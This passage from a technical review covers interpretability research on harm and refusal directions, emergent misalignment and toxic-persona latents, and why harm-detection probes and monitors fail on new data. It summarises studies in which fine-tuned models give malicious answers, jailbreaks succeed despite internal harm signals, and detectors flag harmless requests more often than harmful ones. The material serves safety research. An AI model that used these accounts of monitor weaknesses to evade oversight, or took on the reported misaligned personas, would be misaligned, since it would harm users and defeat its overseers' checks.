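On a set of moderation examples from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected between 20.0% and 50.9% of unsafe text, depending on the category. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples from the same source to the detector's harmful group, the range rose to 83.3% to 94.7%. These figures cover only unsafe text, so they don't show whether false alarms increased.

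The harm reading was more robust to fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but the harm readings for those instructions barely changed.

### Different kinds of harm

The poor results on new data may be partly because harm has several directions. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction for each category in a set of labelled harmful questions. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories. The refusal directions were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.89 between the direction for that same category and the others.

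The inverted question showed that these differences affect behaviour. The researchers took requests about hate, harassment and violence, shifted Qwen2's activations away from harm along one category's direction at a time, and counted how often the model answered "No".

| Source of the harmfulness direction | "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
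| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

A direction averaged over all categories therefore worked on only about half of these requests. Under the subspace definition of disentanglement, harm could still be a single factor with several dimensions. But a monitor that uses one average direction may miss categories that contribute little to the average.

### Objections to the positions

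The low similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because the two are taken at different tokens. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.16 for directions taken this way in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, but 0.977 when both are taken at the last token of the instruction.

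At a single token, the subtraction gives nearly the same result for both directions because they come from largely the same requests. Models tend to refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so sorting by either label produces similar groups. The value of 0.16 shows that the contrast changes between the instruction and the last marker, but the angle doesn't establish that one direction represents harm and the other refusal, which depends on the exceptions and the inverted question.

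The last token of the instruction may also carry information unrelated to harm. If harmful and harmless examples tend to end with different words or punctuation, the direction will partly track those endings. Pairing harmful and harmless requests that end with the same word would remove this difference.

Three models are also a small sample. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared which jailbreaks worked on 150 1-billion-parameter models. The correlation was 0.984 between models that came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the order of later training examples, but only 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same data with different random seeds. These correlations measure behaviour, not directions, but they suggest that findings about one model may not hold exactly even for another trained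 in the same way.

### Replications in newer models

Later studies mostly find some separation between harm and refusal, but its size depends on the model and the layer. Chua and colleagues found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 and most separate in the late layers. Across five model families, they found the clearest separation within the prompt in Llama and Gemma, and the least in Mistral and Qwen. But their account of Qwen is inconsistent, because they also report similarities of only 0.05 to 0.17 in most of its layers.

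They also studied activations during the response, averaged over its first 32 tokens. For two of three families of jailbreak, either the harm reading or the refusal reading was low while the model processed the prompt, but both were high once it had begun a harmful response. The model's activations therefore contained information about the harm, yet it continued the response. In Llama 3.1, prompts from one of these families had a low harm reading and a high refusal reading, yet the jailbreaks succeeded, so a high value on the refusal direction evidently does not guarantee a refusal.

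*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) extends the comparison to conversations where an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns. It reports low similarity between harm directions and directions that separate successful attacks from failed ones. The directions for attack success may only partly reflect refusal, since an attack can fail for other reasons.

Causal tests have been less consistent. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the inverted-question experiment and found that the harmfulness direction changed 33% of answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. But in a controlled version of the Llama experiment, which compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of equal length, the harmfulness direction changed no answers and shifted the model towards calling requests safe.

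*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studies a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network process each token. The harm direction had a similarity of at most 0.10 with the change in activations that accompanies refusal. The harm signal was strongest in the middle layers, while the refusal signal grew into the late ones. When the researchers added the harm direction at a single middle layer, the effect faded before reaching the output. We can therefore read harm from this model's activations, but it's less clear how much the model uses the harm direction.

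Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly whether a model uses such directions, with 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2025. The experiment copied part of one request's activation into its partner's and measured how much the refusal reading changed, as a share of the change from copying the whole activation. The harm direction alone accounted for 33% of that change. A set of 16 directions for broader moral content accounted for only 24% of the change in refusal, but 66% of the change in the model's moral judgments.

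This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends more on harm than on moral content in general. The evidence is limited because the uncertainty interval for one version of the difference between the two effects includes zero. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, so there was little refusal to explain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harm direction accounted for 0.59 of the effect on refusal and the broader moral directions for 0.85, so refusal in that model seems to depend on more than harm.

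### More than one refusal direction

Refusal may not have a unique direction either. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Tom Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that whole cones of directions can control refusal. A cone consists of every combination of a few directions with non-negative weights. For two directions r₁ and r₂, it contains every

r = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂, with a₁ and a₂ at least 0 and not both 0

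If the two are at right angles, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and any arrow in it will do.

A claim about the similarity between harm and refusal has to consider the whole cone of refusal directions, because harm can have a low similarity with one direction and a higher similarity with another. In an invented three-dimensional example, the refusal directions r₁ and r₂ are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the harm direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8). A researcher who had found only r₁ would conclude that harm and refusal are separate, because the similarity between harm and r₁ is 0, but the similarity between harm and r₂ is 0.6.

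Even directions at right angles may not be separate mechanisms. Later layers are nonlinear, so a change along one direction can alter the effect of a change along another. Wollschläger and colleagues argue that we have to account for these nonlinear effects to identify distinct mechanisms.

The direction for refusal also varies with the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including requests that are beyond a model's abilities or too vague to answer. Steering with any of these directions gave a similar trade-off between refusing more of the requests that the model should refuse and refusing too many others. In a sparse autoencoder, the categories shared a core of refusal latents, which may explain the similarity. Each category also had its own latents, which affected the style of the refusal.

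This doesn't necessarily conflict with the similar refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues found. All their categories were kinds of harm, and in the newer study the directions for safety refusals were also closer to one another than to the other directions.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tests how a direction derived from refusals of harmful content affects the style of Gemma 2 9B's responses. The researchers added the direction when asking the model questions about itself that it already refused to answer. The model still refused, but its wording became more like a refusal of harmful content. A direction with a harm-related label can therefore mainly change how a refusal sounds.

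Single words can also move a model along the refusal direction. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) examined the activation just before the response begins, where Arditi and colleagues measured refusal. In eight models, harm-related words shifted this activation in a common direction, whether or not they carried the meaning of the request. Adding one such word to a harmless prompt was enough to make a model refuse. A direction that responds to isolated words would be a poor measure of harm, even though it predicts refusal well.

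### Taking the vectors apart

Sparse autoencoders are another way to separate harm from refusal. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wei Jie Yeo and colleagues that found separate latents for the two. However, the harm latents often corresponded to dangerous words in the prompt, a narrower property than harm.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found 2,538 latents that affect refusal in Gemma 2 2B and 110 in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the latents' labels were about harm or violence, but most were about programming constructs and punctuation. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the text used to write the labels may be unsuitable, or that the latents represent general grammar. Their search also began with latents close to the refusal direction, so it could have missed harm latents that point in other directions.

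Many of these latents were redundant. On the harmful prompts, 77 of the 110 in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive. Prakash and colleagues conclude that some become active only when others are switched off, and then help preserve the refusal. This complicates the test for use, because removing a latent may have no effect if another takes over its role.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, broke a single safety-related vector into parts. They computed the vector as the difference in mean activations between prompt-response pairs labelled safe and those labelled very unsafe. To find its parts, they matched each activation from an unsafe response with the most similar one from a safe response and subtracted the two. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 latents on these differences. Its decoder has no constant term, so it rebuilds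 each difference as a sum of at most 16 directions with non-negative weights.

To label each direction, they steered the model along it and had a language model describe how the responses changed. They tested the label on other instructions and discarded directions that were irrelevant, repetitive or poorly described. This left four to seven directions for each combination of model and layer. Most were about particular subjects, such as cyberattacks, explosives, disinformation or emotional manipulation. In three of the four combinations, one of the remaining directions corresponded to describing the request or its subject as illegal or unethical. Before filtering, the directions included some form of rejection in all four.

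The vector for "unsafe" therefore included a part for rejecting unsafe requests as well as parts for several kinds of harm. This may explain why steering with the whole vector did not make responses more harmful in three of the four combinations. Hiramatsu and colleagues found evidence, mainly in the earlier layers, that the rejection part counteracted the others.

Steering with the parts usually gave more consistent results than steering with the whole. The researchers steered the model on 128 instructions and had a language model name the main concept in each response. They then measured how similar these concepts were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

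| Model and layer | Whole vector | Average of its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 |

In the first row, the whole vector mostly produced text about cyberattacks, so it was consistent but represented only one kind of harm. Some of the improvement in the other rows comes from discarding unclear directions. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to individual differences chosen at random, and these also became more consistent than the whole vector, though usually less so than the autoencoder's parts. They use "disentangled" to mean that the parts have distinguishable effects, and don't claim that the parts are at right angles or match the true factors.

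### How the two directions score

The tests for a harm dimension also work for refusal if we change the label. A near miss for refusal is a harmful request that the model accepts, or a harmless request that resembles one it would refuse.

| Test | Harmfulness direction as "harm" | Refusal direction as "refusal" |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | Mixed: good on some jailbreaks, weak on other datasets | Fairly good across kinds of harm |
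| Near misses | Good on refused harmless requests | Good on average, with exceptions among jailbreaks |
| Use | Supported in several models, but one replication failed its control | Strong |
| Selectivity | Separates harm from refusal, but varies by kind of harm | Depends on the model |
| Correction | Not tested directly | Changes refusals in both directions |
| Simple rivals | Not tested against word counts | Single words can change the reading |

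The refusal direction's label is better supported than the harmfulness direction's, partly because refusal is easier to define and observe. But how selectively the direction affects refusal varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing it from OLMo-3 lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgments only slightly, from 75% to 73%. In Llama 3.1, removing it lowered accuracy from 75% to 60.4%, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 74.7%.

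The evidence missing for the harmfulness direction is mainly about whether correcting a wrong harm reading also corrects the model's judgement. False refusals of questions like the one about the lights are poor test cases, because the harm reading is usually correct and the mistake occurs later. Persuasive jailbreaks would be better test cases when the harm reading is negative despite the request being harmful. If the direction represents harm, raising the reading to the level of a plain version of the same request should make the model recognise the danger. The same change should not make the model treat persuasive but harmless requests as dangerous.

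## Latents behind broadly misaligned behaviour

Harm and refusal directions concern how a model handles a single request, but fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Other narrow datasets have the same effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Bad car advice and bank robbery have little obvious connection, so researchers have looked for a latent that links them.

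### The toxic persona latent

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for latents behind broad misalignment by comparing models before and after fine-tuning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026). They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time, then tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. A language model graded the responses as misaligned if they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Fine-tuning on any set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not.

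The search had four steps:

- Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts, and pass their activations through a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents.
- Rank the latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning on insecure code or obviously wrong advice, and keep the top 1,000.
- Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the ones that cause the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
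- Label the ten strongest.

The strongest latent was tenth in the ranking. Steering the original GPT-4o with it made 57% of answers misaligned, up from 0%. By comparison, the model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the models fine-tuned on bad advice did so 56% to 71% of the time. Steering with the next three latents, all related to sarcasm, produced 43%, 38% and 23%. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction reduced misalignment, but by different amounts. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, it removed almost all misalignment from the insecure-code model but not from the one trained on bad legal advice.

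Wang and colleagues labelled the latent "toxic persona". In web text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about the people they shot at. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks and on text that users have flagged as offensive. Its direction promotes words like "killing" and "executions", and steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The OpenAI summary uses the name "misaligned persona" for what appears to be the same latent, with the same top example.

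A test comparing persona jailbreaks with other jailbreaks gives some support to the word "persona" in the latent's label. Persona jailbreaks tell the model to play a character without rules, while others use a different trick, such as claiming to need the information for historical research. The latent's peak activation separated persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93. The word "misaligned" seems too broad, because steering with the latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. Steering with one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors.

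The latent could also serve as a warning sign. Its rise in activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, although Wang and colleagues had already used about half of those misaligned models to rank the latents. Experiments that mixed good and bad training data give stronger evidence. The latent's activation rose when only 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. The score did not rise until bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

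But low activation of the toxic persona latent doesn't prove that a model is safe. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some models became both misaligned and incoherent while the latent showed little activity. They think this is a different effect.

After retraining on just 120 examples of secure code, the insecure-code model gave only one answer that counted as misaligned, and that answer was ambiguous. Retraining it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%, but the latent's activation did not return to its original level. This version also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so it had lost most of its broad misalignment but kept some of what it had learned from the insecure code.

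Wang and colleagues also tested why training would activate such a latent. They steered the model with the latent before any fine-tuning and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the wrong-answer datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Training can therefore lower the loss on bad car advice by activating a character who gives bad advice, which also brings out the character's other habits.

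### Latents that became less active

That explanation leaves out the latents whose activation fell. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* repeated the search with the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most. Many of the best latents for repairing misaligned models were related to answering questions or giving advice.

Restoring the latent whose activation had fallen furthest was the most effective, bringing both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. OpenAI labelled this latent "assistant persona" because it is most active on explanatory web text and, in chats, on the marker that opens the assistant's reply.

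Suppressing the assistant latents in the original model mostly had little effect. In contrast, amplifying the toxic persona latent in the original model caused misalignment, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned persona latents as driving misalignment and the assistant latents as protecting against it. If that is right, no single latent represents the whole change, and a monitor should track both kinds.

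### Why the largest change need not be a cause

Both searches began with the latents whose activation changed most. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out that these latents do not necessarily cause the behaviour. For instance, a latent for medical vocabulary might become much more active after training on bad health advice without making any answer malicious. The comparison also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

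Their alternative needs only the misbehaving model, and estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular completion. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, d the latent's decoder direction, and ā the average activation over many prompts. L is the model's loss on the completion, the negative logarithm of its probability. We replace the reading a·d with its average value, ā·d, and see how the loss changes:

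ΔL = L(with reading ā·d) − L(with reading a·d)

If ΔL is positive, the completion has become less likely, so the latent had been supporting it. Computing ΔL exactly would take a separate run of the model for each latent, and these autoencoders typically have two million.

A first-order Taylor approximation avoids the extra runs by treating the loss as a straight line. The change in loss is then the slope multiplied by the change in the reading. If g is the gradient of L with respect to a, the slope along d is g·d, and the reading changes by (ā − a)·d. This gives the attribution:

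ΔL ≈ −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

The same gradient g works for every latent. Suppose a latent has a reading of 3, an average of 1 and a slope of −0.2. Its attribution is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4, so resetting the latent to its average would multiply the completion's probability by about e^−0.4, or 0.67. A latent with a reading of 9 and a slope of zero has an attribution of zero, however much fine-tuning raised its reading. A latent with a steep slope also has an attribution of zero if its reading equals its average. Steering with that latent might produce the behaviour, but it didn't contribute to this completion.

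The approximation fails when the slope changes between the two readings. Suppose the completion's probability is 1/(1 + e^−u) for a reading u. At u = 6 the probability is 99.8% and the loss is almost flat, with a slope of about −0.0025. If the average reading is −2, the formula gives a change in loss of 0.02. The actual change is 2.12, because the probability would drop to 12%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention more accurate methods for such cases but use the simple formula.

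The method averages the attribution over the prompt's tokens, does the same for a completion of the same prompt without the behaviour, and subtracts the second average from the first. The subtraction removes much of what the two completions share, such as their topic. The method then averages the differences over many pairs of completions.

They tried the method on two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and become broadly misaligned, and they collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions from it. The second sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and they collected 148 pairs from it. For each model, they took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and the 100 with the largest difference in activation, then steered with all of them. In both models, more of the latents chosen by attribution affected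 the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

This independent check matters because the formula gives only an estimate. The formula also uses the reading along a latent's direction instead of the latent's own value in the code, so other latents with overlapping directions contribute to the score.

### "Misaligned", "provocative" or neither

The same latent had the highest attribution and the strongest steering effect in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The first figure must be in percentage points, since the steered model had shown no misaligned behaviour beforehand. Dupre la Tour and Mossing labelled the latent "provocative". The table compares the evidence for this label with the evidence for the two persona latents.

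| Latent | Text on which it is most active | Tokens it promotes | Text under steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters, persona jailbreaks | "killing", "attackers", "executions" | Answers from a comically evil character |
| Assistant persona | Explanations, the start of the assistant's reply | "Generally", "Suggestions", "Depends" | Clear, neutral, practical advice |
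| Provocative | Political argument and emotional public commentary | "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "evil" | Aggressive and incendiary, often with violent rhetoric |

The label "misaligned" fits the provocative latent's effects but not its inputs. Developers don't want either of the behaviours it causes, but the inputs include long arguments about civic policy, which aren't misaligned answers even when the writer is furious.

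"Provocative" fits all three columns better, but it doesn't explain the second behaviour very well. A model that validates a user's mistaken beliefs is usually agreeing with the user, not provoking anyone. Some of the promoted tokens, such as "EVERYTHING", "utterly" and "embrace", suggest a third label, "emphatic". An assistant that had lost its restraint might threaten people in answer to one question and gush over a user's bad idea in answer to another. This is speculative, but it can be tested, because the three labels predict different activations on new text:

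| Text | "Misaligned" | "Provocative" | "Emphatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An angry but honest editorial about water bills | low | high | high |
| Calm advice to take a dangerous dose of a medicine | high | low | low |
| An ecstatic review of a bakery | low | low | high |

The latent's strongest examples resemble the editorial, which is already evidence against "misaligned" as a description of what the latent detects. The second row matters most for a safety monitor, and its examples could come from Wang and colleagues' subtly wrong health answers. The third row would show whether "provocative" or "emphatic" fits better.

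The latent's effect on the output needs a separate test. We could steer an aligned model with the latent, have another model rewrite the answers in a neutral tone without changing what they recommend, and regrade them. If the rewritten answers are still graded as misaligned, the latent changes what the model recommends, and the label "misaligned" is at least partly right. If they are not, the latent mainly changes the tone, which explains the original grades. We could also suppress the latent in the model trained on bad health information. If its answers became polite but its medical claims stayed wrong, that would support the label "provocative" or "emphatic".

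For now, "provocative" is the best-supported of the three labels. Anyone relying on the label "misaligned" to monitor a model could expect false alarms on opinion columns and might miss dangerous advice written in a calm tone.

### Directions found without an autoencoder

Other researchers have controlled the same behaviour without an autoencoder, so their results do not depend on how a particular autoencoder divides the activations into latents. As Wang and colleagues summarise, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) subtracted a misaligned model's mean activations on aligned answers from its mean activations on misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Models trained on different bad data therefore seem to converge on a similar direction.

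They also found separate directions for specific kinds of misalignment, so the general direction may be a mixture, like the "unsafe" vector that Hiramatsu and colleagues decomposed into several kinds of harm. If the misaligned answers are angrier than the aligned ones, the direction will also contain anger.

In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) instead started by choosing a character trait, such as evil, and then computed the difference in mean activations between responses that showed it and responses that didn't. This makes the intended meaning clear, but the direction still depends on how the examples express the trait. If most of the evil responses sound like theatrical villains, the vector may capture that way of speaking better than it captures quiet fraud.

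### Villains in web text

The persona explanation assumes that models learn these characters in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, on huge amounts of text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of text that might be responsible. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, which made 17% to 35% of the models' responses to eight standard questions misaligned. For comparison, they trained other copies on good answers in the same domains, so that latents for medicine or law would rise in both sets of models and cancel out.

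Most of the latents with the largest changes had labels unrelated to alignment, such as prompt structure or particular tokens. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 candidates whose labels did seem relevant, and about a fifth of these caused misalignment when steered.

| Model | Candidates that worked | Strongest latent, by label | Misaligned answers under steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% |
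| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% |

The labels helped to identify latents that cause misalignment. In the three smaller models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with latents chosen at random from those that had risen most. These caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the candidates. But four out of five latents with a relevant label still did not have the effect the label suggested. How much a latent had risen did not predict its effect either, which agrees with Dupre la Tour and Mossing.

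Only one of the four strongest latents clearly resembles the toxic persona. Steering Gemma 2 with its three best latents produced different kinds of answer to the same question, including a demand for worship and rigid views on gender. The misalignment score counts all of these, so a high score doesn't show that a latent represents misalignment in general. Raising latents that had fallen during fine-tuning repaired misaligned models about as well as suppressing the harmful ones. After medical training, raising a latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced Llama's misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%, and raising one for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced Gemma 2's from 27.5% to 1.3%.

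Vetter and colleagues looked for text related to 23 misalignment-causing latents by running a million web documents through the models and ranking the documents by how active each latent was. Common themes in the highest-ranked documents were fictional villains, manipulation and domination. The sarcasm latents were active on mocking text about many subjects. The models' training data is not public, so these documents only indicate what kind of text might have shaped the latents.

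Vetter and colleagues tested the connection more directly by fine-tuning on the documents, with mixed results. Human-written text, cleaned up and paired with suitable prompts, led to at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and the run that reached this figure also produced 32% incoherent answers. They then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After fine-tuning on these, 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and less than 10% were incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents led to only 4.0% misaligned answers, so both the content and the form of the text mattered. Villainous text may have to look like an assistant's answer before it affects how the model acts as an assistant, although some other property of machine-written text could also be responsible.

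### Persona or something else

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, examined Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. For each of four domains, Nadaf summarised these differences as a four-dimensional subspace. Pairs of these subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Random subspaces of that size would overlap by less than 0.001.

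Nadaf built a matching subspace for style, and its overlap with the shared persona subspace was only 0.18, which is some evidence that a persona direction is not just about tone. But the style contrasts were of the formal-versus-casual kind and did not test provocation. A reckless speaker may also be provocative, so provocation could still be part of the persona subspace.

Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of equal size made no difference. Adding it to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the subspace affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that it is specific to broad misalignment, because removing it also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad advice. The experiment also can't show that the persona came from pre-training,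 since Nadaf extracted it from a model already trained to follow instructions.

Another of Nadaf's results does not fit the persona explanation well. Betley and colleagues had found that insecure code caused much less broad misalignment when the training data presented it as material for a security course, which suggested that the model learns from the code author's apparent intentions. Nadaf's models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the educational version. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first training step, but it was small and did not appear in the models' answers.

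Some explanations of emergent misalignment don't involve a persona. According to Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute it to superposition. Bad training data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if the latents active on that data have directions close to those of toxic latents. Fine-tuning could then strengthen the toxic latents just because their directions are close.

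*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether the assistant shifts towards a harmful persona or the model becomes worse at keeping its personas apart (a collapse). It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original questionnaire answers when it plays other characters. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct and consistent, the persona could shift without a collapse. If preserving the other characters also kept the assistant harmless, the label "toxic persona" might describe a symptom of the collapse instead of its cause.

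## How well harm and deception detectors hold on new data

A detector trained to recognise harm may have learned to recognise vocabulary or format instead. We can check this by testing it on new data that are still harmful but use different vocabulary and formats. The detector should still work only if it relies on a dimension that tracks harm.

A harm detector can easily learn the format of requests instead of whether they are harmful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of ordinary chatbot tasks, with harmful ones from HarmBench. They then looked for the sparse autoencoder latents that best separated the two groups. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks, because some of the harmless requests were questions while all the harmful ones were instructions. A detector built on this latent would do well on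 that dataset, but on new data it would classify questions as harmless, including "How can I make some counterfeit money?"

### When harmful requests are rare

Even a detector that does track harm can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a latent fires on 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless, so the latent fires on 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

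95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087

or about 9%.

Most studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0.5 for random guessing, and below 0.5 for a detector that tends to score harmless examples higher. For a latent that either fires or doesn't, the AUROC is the average of the share of harmful requests it catches (95%) and the share of harmless requests it doesn't flag (99%), which is 0.97. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2% on new data, the AUROC would fall only to 0.965, but the share of alarms that are correct would fall to about 4.5%.

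Such alarms can still be useful as a first filter. In the original example, the latent would flag about 1,100 of the 100,000 requests for a slower, more accurate check, which takes far less work than checking them all. But the latent would be a poor basis for blocking users automatically.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Smith and colleagues found the question-mark latent during a larger comparison, which tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe on a few latents to generalize better to new data than a linear probe on the whole activation, which can more easily fit accidental patterns.

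They first removed the formatting differences they had found, then made both classes harder to classify. They put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and labeled them "harmful" even if the jailbreak worked. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but only asked for something like its word count. The training data had 4,046 examples. The test on new data used 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

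The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on further examples of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the new data. The researchers had expected the opposite. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

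This is partly because the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained plain probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations, the AUROC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.039 to 0.048 on new data. The lost information therefore mattered mostly for unfamiliar requests. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no small set of latents for it. They could not tell how much each explanation contributes.

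The comparison slightly favours the plain probe, because the researchers had used the autoencoder to clean the data. Without that step, the plain probe might have learned to rely on question marks too. The researchers suspect that simpler methods would also have exposed the problem. They gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of these results and similar ones from other groups.

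*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) tested probes with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted data. Sparse autoencoders sometimes did better than simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) had more mixed results. In detecting whether a question can be answered, plain probes did better within a dataset, but both methods transferred unevenly to other datasets. A plain probe that detects harmful intent well in one model therefore may not work as well for other concepts.

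### Probes that fail on unseen datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that detecting harmful requests is far from solved, even though a detector can reach an AUROC of 0.999 on new data. They trained a classifier on the last token's activation in the final layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples.

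They then took classifiers trained on Alpaca and one set of malicious requests and applied them to three unseen datasets. Dolly contains harmless requests, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of each dataset that the classifiers flagged as malicious, for the largest model in each family.

| Model | Malicious training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
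|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

In five of the six rows, the classifier flagged harmless Dolly requests more often than harmful HarmBench ones. A badly placed threshold can't explain this, because it would affect both datasets equally and leave the harmful requests with higher scores overall.

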